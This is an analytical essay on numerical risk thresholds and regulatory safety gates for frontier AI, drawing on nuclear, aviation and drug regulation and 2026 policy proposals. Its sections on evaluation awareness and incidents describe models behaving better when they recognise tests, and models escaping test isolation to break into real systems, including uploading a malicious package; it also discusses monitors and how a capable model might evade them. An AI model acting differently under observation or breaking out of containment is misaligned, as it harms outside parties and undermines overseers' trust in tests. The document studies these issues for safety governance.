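American nuclear regulators put a number on how much risk a reactor may add to its neighbours' lives. The frameworks of frontier AI developers mostly use words instead, such as "strong" arguments and "sufficient" safeguards. A regulator who wanted a numerical safety gate for AI might rule that no company may release a model that adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. For such a rule to work, five things have to be true:

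- Somebody can specify the harm precisely enough to count it.
- Somebody can set bounds on the conditions in which people will use the model.
- Somebody can estimate how likely the harm is.
- The model behaves in use as it behaved in tests.
- The model's safeguards fail independently, so that multiplying their failure rates gives the right answer.

Aircraft brakes come fairly close to meeting all five conditions. General-purpose AI models have trouble with each of them, though to very different degrees.

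### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a stated likelihood and severity of harm above which an activity may not proceed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares risk thresholds with the computing-power and capability thresholds that governments and companies already use. The existing thresholds are easier to check, but they are only indirect measures of harm. A risk threshold is defined by the harm itself, although nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably.

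They see advantages in stating a risk threshold anyway. A regulator can apply one standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas separate capability thresholds may allow much more risk in one area than in the other. A company that fixes the threshold in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The regulator also doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which might soon become outdated.

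If permission to release a model depends on a risk estimate, the company has a reason to produce a low one. Because there have been few incidents to learn from, the estimate depends heavily on judgement, and the company can lower it without stating anything false. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it, which makes it harder for any one assessor to aim for a particular overall estimate.

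They conclude that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company would first set a limit on risk. It would then build a risk model that maps the steps from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. The company would test for those abilities as its capability thresholds. If the estimated risk was high, the company could also run more tests or refer the decision to its board or a regulator.

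The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses its safety goals similarly, to judge its rules rather than to license individual plants. But setting capability thresholds this way doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the risk model is wrong by a factor of ten, the capability threshold will be wrong too, and the error will be harder to see because the threshold no longer includes a risk estimate.

### Specifying the harm

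A limit on risk has to specify a period and a place. A year is a convenient period, but a one-year limit could miss harm that a model had already made likely, because a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon. The American nuclear safety goals apply to people within a few miles of a plant, whereas people anywhere can use an AI model or be harmed by its misuse.

The regulator must also decide which harms count as caused by a model. If it counted every harm that would not have happened without the model, it would include a vast number of cases in which the model played a trivial part. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could cover only direct effects, such as an attack by a user, and exclude indirect ones, such as the effects of unemployment.

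For dangers that already exist, such as cybercrime, regulators would usually count only the increase that AI causes. They would express it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the size of the increase depends on what they compare the model with. Suppose ten companies release equally capable models that together cause 100 deaths a year. Each company could argue that its own model adds almost nothing, because criminals would otherwise use one of the other nine, so all ten models would pass despite the 100 deaths.

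Other industries disagree on how much risk is acceptable, so there is no agreed limit for AI to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual frequency that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Maritime regulators derived their figure by comparing aviation's risks with its benefits, which they estimated from airlines' revenue. This method would work badly for AI, since a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

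These are difficult choices rather than measurement problems, and nuclear regulators had to make similar ones. A regulator could probably write a usable definition now for a narrow harm such as ransomware losses.

### Bounding the conditions of use

The statistical certification scheme that Levy and Perl proposed for neural networks would require a public authority to set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which it applies. The authority wouldn't need access to the system's internal workings. The developer would have to repeat the tests after any major update or change of use.

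Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians in camera images. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and divide it among three sources of trouble. With invented numbers, the budget might look like this:

| Condition | Share of driving time | Permitted failures per hour in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
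| Glare | 1% | 40 in a billion | 0.4 in a billion |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 200 in a billion | 0.2 in a billion |
| Electronic noise | 100% | 0.4 in a billion | 0.4 in a billion |

Engineers can use the budget to see where to improve the system, and it separates the public decision about risk from the technical work of measuring risk. But Levy and Perl present the example only as a proof of concept and did not certify a real car. Very rare failures also remain hard to test for. Levy and Perl limit the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which they acknowledge is very cautious. By that formula, keeping the error within one in a billion at 99% confidence would take more than 2 quintillion images.

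For a language model, the authority would have to define a range of possible text, and small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Levy and Perl cite a study in which minor changes to prompts made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. Their method also relies on scores fitting a normal curve, which a language model's scores often don't when testers add typing errors to prompts. In one exhaustive check, the estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of the truth, but the method can't guarantee that accuracy when the scores don't fit the curve.

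The certificate would also not cover deliberate attacks or any input outside the agreed range. A certificate with those limits could suit a camera or a program that sorts invoices, but it is much less useful for a frontier model, which companies sell because customers can use it for tasks nobody listed in advance.

### From test scores to ransomware losses

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to use AI test results to estimate harm. It models nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten criminals break into small and medium-sized companies through unpatched software, steal and encrypt the companies' data, then demand a ransom.

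The researchers first estimated the risk without significant help from AI:

| Input | Most likely value | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs making this kind of attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds technically | About 6% | Each of nine steps has its own range |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 30% | 15% to 50% |

The 6% comes from multiplying the chances of success at the nine steps, such as getting in (60%) and running malicious code (50%). Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × 0.3, or about 38 ransoms a year. If each ransom were the roughly $100,000 that these gangs hope for, victims would pay about $3.8 million a year, not counting the cost of restoring their systems. The full method draws random values from each range instead of multiplying single figures.

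All of these inputs involve judgement. To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 criminal groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its developers. They assumed that about 200 were gangs of the right size, that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those got in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs. If the errors in all the inputs are independent, a rough calculation gives a 90% range for yearly ransoms whose high end is more than a hundred times its low end.

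The effect of AI comes on top of this, and is partly measured by how many tasks a model can complete on two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws. The best results available to the researchers in late 2025 were 55% and 12.5%, respectively. But *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that no cybersecurity benchmark links scores to concrete threats, such as a model that could carry out ransomware attacks on its own. Murray and colleagues therefore asked nine security experts to make the link. The experts looked at a task, imagined that criminals had a model able to complete it, and estimated how each input would change. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

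The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of gangs, and disagreed more as the tasks got harder. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently having ignored that value. Only nine of the 43 people the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had an AI model play five imaginary specialists. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware case, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

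A gap that large could decide whether a model passes. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add up to $5 million a year in ransoms. A panel that expected ransoms to rise by half would estimate the increase at $1.9 million, and the model would pass. A panel that expected ten times that increase would estimate $19 million, and the model would fail with the same test scores.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They assume that criminals can get around any safeguards, and they don't model how defenders would respond, so they may overstate the risk. They also leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which would understate it. They consider comparisons more useful, such as which steps in an attack AI makes easier. Some of these comparisons also look doubtful. In two of the nine cases, the estimated risk fell when attackers used AI from 2025, partly because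 the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates.

Ransomware is also one of the easier risks to measure. Criminals attack companies constantly, so there is some record of attacks, although victims and attackers rarely report failed attempts. There is no comparable record of AI systems escaping human control.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Testers could estimate some parts of a risk model directly. Suppose they send an AI model 10,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. After *n* tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is 3 in 10,000. If users sent 100 million similar requests in a year, as many as 30,000 could still succeed.

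Even this modest bound holds only if real requests resemble the tests and arrive at random, but an attacker searches for requests that work. If 1 in 10 million possible requests gets past the model's refusals, 10,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding one. An attacker who automates 10 million random attempts has a 63% chance, and can then reuse the successful request or post it online. Among people who have read the post, the failure rate could be close to 100% until the developer fixes the problem.

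More random testing does little to fix this, because the result depends on how hard and how skillfully people attack. Developers can instead hire skilled attackers and record how long they take to succeed. This is useful evidence, but it measures the effort an attack requires. To turn it into a yearly probability, developers have to guess how many people will make that effort.

The tests may also be less independent than they look. If 10,000 prompts are variations on 100 questions, they test a much narrower range of situations than 10,000 independent prompts would.

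### Whether an agent does the same thing twice

Even without an attacker, a system that passes a test once may fail it the next time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web or changing a booking. Each agent attempted 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, five times each. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail a fifth of the time.

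They defined twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency: whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time
- robustness: whether it copes with rewording, changed formats and broken tools
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches its success
- safety: how often it breaks a rule, such as by issuing the wrong refund, and how bad the consequences are

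One of the consistency measures is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds and an agent that always fails both score 1, because users know what to expect from them. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36.

Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Agents that could do a task often failed on some attempts, even though the researchers had switched off deliberate randomness where they could. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Newer models predicted their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules.

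Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an average can hide rare, severe failures. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the other 1% would still have a good average.

The study covers only two sets of tasks and one way of running the agents on each, and it relied on an AI model to detect broken rules. The newest models it tested date from mid-2026, before Claude Fable 5.2. The researchers discarded 24 of the original 50 customer-service tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in them, such as wrong answers in the answer key. Still, other people can repeat these measurements, so they are a better basis for a safety gate than an expert's guess about criminal gangs. The measurements cover ordinary mistakes, but the study did not test deliberate attacks.

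### Models that recognise tests

A car in a crash test can't react to being tested, but an AI model might. When asked, frontier models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises the evidence on whether this changes their behaviour. In one study, adding or removing passages about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Across models, mentions of being tested often accompany safer behaviour.

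Other studies found weaker or less consistent effects. When researchers adjusted how strongly models registered that they were in a test, the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Another study found that adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of reasoning models with public weights. But removing the remarks may not remove the awareness, since models may behave more safely because of what they learned about tests in training, without mentioning it.

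In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 real tasks, but recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 10,000 tests it would misbehave 0.5 times on average, so it would have about a 61% chance of a perfect result. After a perfect result, the testers would be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 3 in 10,000, when the true rate was 10 in 10,000. A model with the same failure rate that could not recognise tests would almost certainly misbehave at least once.

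In 2026 some models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as simulated. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

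The testers had given the models false information, which partly excuses the models' actions. But a person who is told that a building is empty is still expected to stop demolishing it if they hear voices inside. The incidents also make it harder to interpret tests that are presented to a model as simulations. A model that attacks a system in such a test may only be doing what the simulation seems to call for, but the testers can't assume that it would refrain from attacking a real system.

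### Safeguards that fail together

The same incidents show how one safeguard can weaken another. The testers relied on isolation from the internet, and might also have hoped that the models would refuse to attack real companies. But they had in effect told the models that the isolation was working, so the models had less reason to be cautious when it failed.

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards understates the risk if they tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose a filter lets through 1 in 100 attacks, and staff who monitor accounts overlook 1 in 100. If these failures are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both. But an attack disguised well enough to fool the filter may also fool the staff. If the staff overlook half of the attacks that beat the filter, 1 in 200 gets past both, which is 50 times as many.

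Engineers can, in principle, handle such common-cause failures by estimating how often the second safeguard fails when the first has failed. Murray and colleagues do something similar by asking experts for the chance of each step in an attack given that the previous step succeeded. Measuring that chance is harder, because a good filter lets few attacks through to study. If only 20 attacks have ever got past the filter, and the staff caught every one, the developer can be 95% confident only that the staff would miss fewer than about 14% of such attacks. Skilled attackers could add to the sample, but they would have to get past the filter first.

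### What other industries do with uncertain numbers

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. Banks, for example, estimate how much they could lose on a bad day, but regulators also require them to show that they would survive a specified recession.

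The US Navy goes furthest towards fixed rules. Its SUBSAFE programme certifies that a submarine's hull will keep water out and that the vessel can recover from flooding. Inspectors want evidence they can verify, such as test results and records of where each part's metal came from, so they don't accept calculated probabilities for certification. Engineers do use probabilities for hazards without a track record, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

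Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to combine the two approaches as well, but explain why fixed rules are hard to apply. An engineer can list the accidents a reactor must withstand and calculate how each part will respond. AI developers train a model instead of designing its parts, so they can't trace its behaviour to components that somebody has checked. The list of possible accidents also has no clear end, a model may find a way around a rule, and nobody can safely stage a real loss of control to study it.

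They therefore call for research into AI systems that developers can prove are safe, and argue that the probability of the worst harms must be zero, which is a stricter standard than the other industries meet. Aviation bans designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, but crashes are still possible, and a proof about software covers only what the people who wrote it thought to describe. Fixed rules can still help without reducing any probability to zero, much as a reactor's containment helps when engineers have missed something in their risk calculation.

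Optimists reply that the early numbers in aviation and nuclear power were also poor. British regulators derived aviation's one-in-a-billion limit from round guesses about accident rates and the number of dangerous failures. The first full calculation of reactor risk came in 1975. It was better suited than the older fixed rules to modelling the kind of interacting equipment failures and human errors that occurred at Three Mile Island four years later. Murray and colleagues argue that these industries spent decades refining their methods and learning from failures. Regulators encouraged this progress by demanding risk modelling, which Touzet and colleagues found they often make compulsory. Publishing a number also lets critics identify the assumption they dispute, which they can't easily do with a phrase like "very unlikely".

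This is a good argument for requiring AI developers to produce estimates, but a weaker one for using those estimates as a pass mark now. Reactor engineers could collect decades of failure records for pumps and valves that hardly changed, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. Estimates for cybercrime could improve fairly quickly if companies reported more attacks, including failed ones, but developers will learn much less from experience about catastrophes that have never happened. Nuclear regulators had better data, yet in 1990, fifteen years after the first full calculation, the NRC decided that the numbers were too uncertain to become licensing requirements.

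## Proposals for AI safety gates and the objections to them

Britain's boiler rules contain no figure for deaths or explosions, so a safety gate can work without a reliable risk estimate. The main proposals for frontier AI also don't use one, and rely on tests and judgement. They differ most on whether anyone outside the company can stop a model. Few address what should happen if the evidence never arrives.

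### The pattern in four other industries

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation to see what AI development could borrow from them. In each industry, a government agency defines the acceptable risk and holds all companies of the same type in its country to the same rules.

| Industry | What a company has to show | What continues afterwards |
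|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Its risk is below a numerical limit, or as low as reasonably practicable, depending on the country | Inspections and regular safety reviews |
| Food | It keeps to limits on residues and additives, and to manufacturing rules | Inspections and audits |
| Medicines | Laboratory studies and clinical trials indicate that the benefits outweigh the risks | Monitoring of side effects, which can change the verdict |
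| Aviation | Designs and procedures meet the safety rules | Audits and routine safety reports |

The comparison found that in late 2024 AI companies chose the acceptable level of risk themselves, instead of having regulators set it as in the other industries. Its clearest model for restarting after a shutdown comes from British nuclear power, where a plant that loses its licence stays shut until the operator has reduced the risk further and the regulator has approved a new safety case.

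Food is the exception among the four industries, because most food businesses only have to register before they start. Regulators rely on common standards and inspections, and require licences for riskier work such as processing animal products. The comparison covers only industries with well-developed safety systems, so it can't show how much of their safety comes from gates.

### Two proposals from June 2026

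OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2. Khan (2026) examines it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, the most capable models would need an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, before public release. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The company would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model "without penalty".

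Khan concludes that this design is not really a gate. It avoids giving a single official the power to censor a product, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim, but it constrains companies least when CAISI has too few staff to keep up. A missed test would count as a pass, whereas a reactor crew that misses a test eventually has to treat the equipment as broken. Khan suggests a limited extension instead.

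Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a stronger system modelled on the FAA. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for outside testers to assess large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's summary of its matching framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations by developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

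Anthropic's proposal resembles aviation certification only loosely. An airliner may not carry passengers until the manufacturer has earned a certificate. Anthropic wants the government to be able to "block or deter" dangerous models, with fines that rise for repeat offences, which could mean that a model goes on sale unless officials find a reason to object. Anthropic also suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach.

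### The November proposals

Amodei's five principles of November 30 extend the gate to earlier stages. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators inside each company would check its safety practices. New models would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve their successors. An agency could block the training or release of a model that had reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls the combination "something close to a license to train".

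*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows more directly from nuclear regulation. The US Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own safeguards, and laboratories that handle germs have similar biosafety levels. Under the framework, federal agencies would publish equivalent levels for AI within six months. Federal examiners based at the companies would check the safeguards while developers built each model.

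A laboratory usually knows which germ it is handling and can look up the biosafety level, but an AI developer has to test a new model to discover its abilities. Some of the necessary tests don't exist yet, so six months is ambitious. The framework also leaves out what an examiner could do about a model with inadequate safeguards, although it proposes penalties for companies that conceal serious risks, mainly in military work.

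| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Amodei, November | *A Safety and Security Framework* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public release of the most capable models | Deployment of large models by large companies | Training, internal use or release | A model's hazard level, during development |
| Evidence | CAISI's evaluation | Company tests and an independent evaluation | Risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators | Examiners' checks on safeguards |
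| Decider | The company | The government | A government agency | Agencies set the levels; nobody has a stated power to block |
| Stop rule | None | The government may block or penalise deployment | The government may block any of the three steps | None stated |
| Restart | Not applicable | Left open | Safety and security catch up with the model's abilities | None stated |

OpenAI has since moved towards limits on development. On November 30, its leaders called for shared caps on AI capability that would rise as safeguards were shown to work, but Parekh notes that they did not name a government body to enforce them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government tests before the release of frontier models. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a power to halt deployment as one of ten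 gaps in Britain's rules.

### Comparisons with medicines and reactors

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called for AI to be approved the way drugs are. This would put the burden of proof on developers and make them weigh benefits against harms. Clinical trials also start with small groups, which would be a sensible way to introduce a model. But a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, according to Amodei, and AI developers replace their models within months. A regulator would have to follow the same order of steps on a much shorter timetable.

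David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and compared AI companies to nuclear plants. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI's trial-and-error method "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" instead (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

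Robinson's comparison is mostly about how to run a company, and a company could apply it without a regulator. It is strongest where one failure would be intolerable, because trial and error only works when the errors are survivable. Amodei thinks that today's models are more like aircraft, but that the most powerful systems could soon be more like weapons-grade nuclear material and need stricter rules.

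### Harm before release

A gate at release would miss anything that went wrong before customers had access to a model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a case from 2026 in which the company's models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

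A thief could also steal an unreleased model or the methods for making it. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) compares a release gate to a plan to brake only when a car gets near a cliff. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work more slowly than expected.

Amodei's November principles largely answer the objection about timing, because they cover training and internal use. Less evidence is available the earlier the gate comes, but regulators can still use an early gate to check things that don't depend on the new model's abilities, such as whether the company can prevent theft. They could then require tests of the model itself at several points during training.

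### Weights that nobody can recall

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy and change it. That makes a recall harder than it was for the breathing machines, which the FDA could ask owners to send back. Khan points out that incident reporting also fails, because the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers. The Commons committee lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as a separate gap.

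A regulator could respond with a stricter gate for published weights. Testers would have to assume that somebody will remove the model's refusals, so they would count only its underlying abilities. This would burden researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and a national rule would not cover models published abroad. The rule could still delay the spread of a dangerous ability from domestic companies and give defenders time to prepare.

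### Products without a fixed use

Regulators approve a medical device for a stated purpose, but a general-purpose model has no such purpose. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) would by default apply existing laws to particular uses of AI in each industry. A hospital regulator, for example, knows far more about misdiagnosis than an AI agency would.

Anthropic's proposal would check only whether a model creates one of four severe dangers, so it avoids certifying every use. It leaves discrimination, fraud and ordinary mistakes to other laws and can work alongside them. Sector rules would do little about a model that helps someone make a weapon, because whoever makes the weapon is unlikely to be a regulated business. But a short list may omit a danger, as the insulin pump's makers omitted allergies.

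### Whether the rules favour large companies

Khan describes mandatory audits as a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it begins to compete with the largest developers. Anthropic's size thresholds would exempt most start-ups. If the required tests cost $10 million, they would take 1% of a company's $1 billion annual research budget. The cost matters less than who designs the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop methods with the companies, and Khan warns that a neutral law based on the industry's own benchmarks would in effect be an industry regime.

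Private testers have their own conflict of interest. Lorica recalls that banks paid the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Khan suggests that the government could do the testing itself, since the United States has only about five frontier developers. It would still need to hire people from those developers, so Khan would add rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs. Public consultation on the methods would also make favouritism easier to spot.

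### If one country stops

A country that halts its own developers may let a rival catch up. Amodei gives this as a reason to reject a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. Chinese companies would probably still gain ground during a halt, since they also do their own research, but less than if they learned nothing from American work.

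Westover estimates that the United States leads China by several months. A gate that delayed a model by six weeks would use up part of that lead, but the repairs at Davis-Besse took two years and the 737 MAX was grounded for 20 months. A country probably could not accept a halt that long unless its rivals were also restrained to some degree. Amodei favours export controls on chips and talks with China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research. It would include verification because neither side trusts the other.

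Competition between companies in the same country is easier to deal with, because one regulator can hold them all to the same rule. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that companies needn't wait for governments, since one firm's accident would damage all of them. He cites the nuclear industry's success in regulating itself.

### Defining self-improvement

Some proposals would pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models. Lorica asks whether such a pause would cover using a coding assistant to improve a training program, or letting it run experiments and choose the best results. Unless the law defines which uses count, it will be unclear what is prohibited.

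Amodei accepts that self-improvement is a matter of degree. His waiting period bars a new model from all work on its successors' capabilities for a fixed time, which avoids having to decide how much self-improvement is too much. It still requires deciding which models are significantly more capable than earlier ones and which work improves capabilities. A tool that finds bugs in training software, for example, could count as safety research, capability research or both.

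*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes instead that companies use no more than a fixed share of their computing power to improve capabilities, and publish audited figures on how they use the whole. It roughly estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, by a year. Computing time is easier to measure than self-improvement, but a company might relabel research as work for customers. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) says such limits look fairly easy to game.

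### Preparing for failures

Gates only work on companies that obey them, while stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks also help against stolen models, foreign models and published weights. Anthropic recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and fixing the software that the internet runs on.

Leicht argues that slower AI progress would give defenders time to do such work, which could reduce the need for detailed safety rules. This is a good argument for speed limits. It also makes resilience look like a less burdensome substitute for gates in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models to repair software. It is less convincing for loss of control, because defences would have to be developed before anyone could stockpile them. Anthropic acknowledges that the resilience agenda is less developed in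 this area.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

Staff at ControlAI, a campaign group, objected that Amodei's June proposal restricted the deployment of powerful AI when the world needed to restrict its development. They also feared that a coalition of democracies racing to superintelligence would still have to cut corners on safety. At the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Westover argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so commercial pressure would turn the gate into a formality. Westover would first slow research directly, for example by barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, and then seek an international ban until researchers know how to build powerful AI safely. Lifland supports Amodei's proposed assessments, embedded evaluators and power to block, but thinks that making the risk very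 small would require slowing AI development for many years.

Other critics think such rules are premature. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and doubts that anyone can yet say who should set the criteria, though he supports training security, incident reporting and short delays for testing. Leicht considers a full pause a blunder, because developers might resume in a worse position. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears that they might never resume, because the investment AI depends on would dry up during a pause. wolajacy considers losing the benefits of superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. The proposals also face political resistance. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, although Democrats will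 control Congress from January. Amodei's ideas have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

The two groups disagree most about which mistake would be worse. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little, and doubts that people would forget to restart something so valuable. Experience in other industries gives both sides some support. The 737 MAX flew again, but nearly 15 years after Fukushima only 15 of Japan's 54 reactors had restarted.

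Westover's objection is also weaker against a gate that blocks any model not shown to be safe. The remaining danger is that officials accept poor evidence under pressure, as they did with the Nimrod, so the gate's criteria must be definite enough for outsiders to notice when that happens.

### One model at a gate where missing evidence means stop

Suppose a company has trained a new model and wants its staff to use it as an agent that writes and runs code. Under rules that a government agency set in advance, the company must first show with 95% confidence that the model takes a forbidden action, such as disabling a security control, in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. Tests that the model recognises as tests don't count.

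By the 3/*p* rule, this takes 3,000 tasks without a forbidden action. The company runs 3,000 and finds none. The agency's reviewers then read the model's written reasoning and find that in 2,400 of the tasks it mentions that the task might be a test. That leaves 600 tasks, which are enough to show only that the rate is below 1 in 200.

The model halts here, although nobody has found it doing anything wrong and it may be perfectly safe. Staff must keep using the previous model, and the company must let only testers use the new one. A reactor crew gets extra time for a late test if the equipment has a good record, but this model has no record.

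The company can resume by supplying the missing 2,400 tasks. If the model still recognises four tests in five, the company will need to run 12,000 more to get 2,400 that the model doesn't recognise. If more realistic tests reduce the recognition rate to half, it will need only 4,800. The agency should also look for signs that the model recognises tests without mentioning it, because the company could otherwise pass by training the model not to mention it.

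Suppose the company succeeds. Its staff give the model 5,000 tasks a week, so at the permitted rate it could take up to about five forbidden actions a week. The agency allows this use for 90 days on condition that the model has no internet access and that a separate monitoring system checks every action before it takes effect. The permission lapses if the company doesn't deliver the monitoring results on time.

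Next, the company asks to release the model to customers, who would give it a million tasks a day. At the same rate, it could attempt 1,000 forbidden actions a day. The agency's limit for release is one unblocked forbidden action in a million tasks. Testing this directly would take 3 million tasks in which the model attempts nothing forbidden and doesn't recognise that it is being tested, so the company relies on its monitor instead. Experts stage 3,000 forbidden actions and the monitor blocks them all, which suggests that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the limits on the model's rate of attempts and the monitor's rate of misses both hold, multiplying them gives one unblocked forbidden action in a million tasks.

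The reviewers halt the model again because it is better at hacking than the experts who staged the actions, so the monitor might miss things that only the model would try. To resume, the company could train a copy of the model to misbehave and repeat the test in an isolated system. It could also ask for a narrower release in which the model can answer questions but can't run code, as long as the model passes separate tests of what its answers could help people do.

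If the company later asks to publish the weights, the case for release no longer applies, because users can run the model without the monitor. The agency also could not usefully withdraw its permission once the weights are public. To win approval, the company would have to show that the model is unable to cause severe harm even after someone has trained away its refusals, which is probably impossible for a model this good at hacking.
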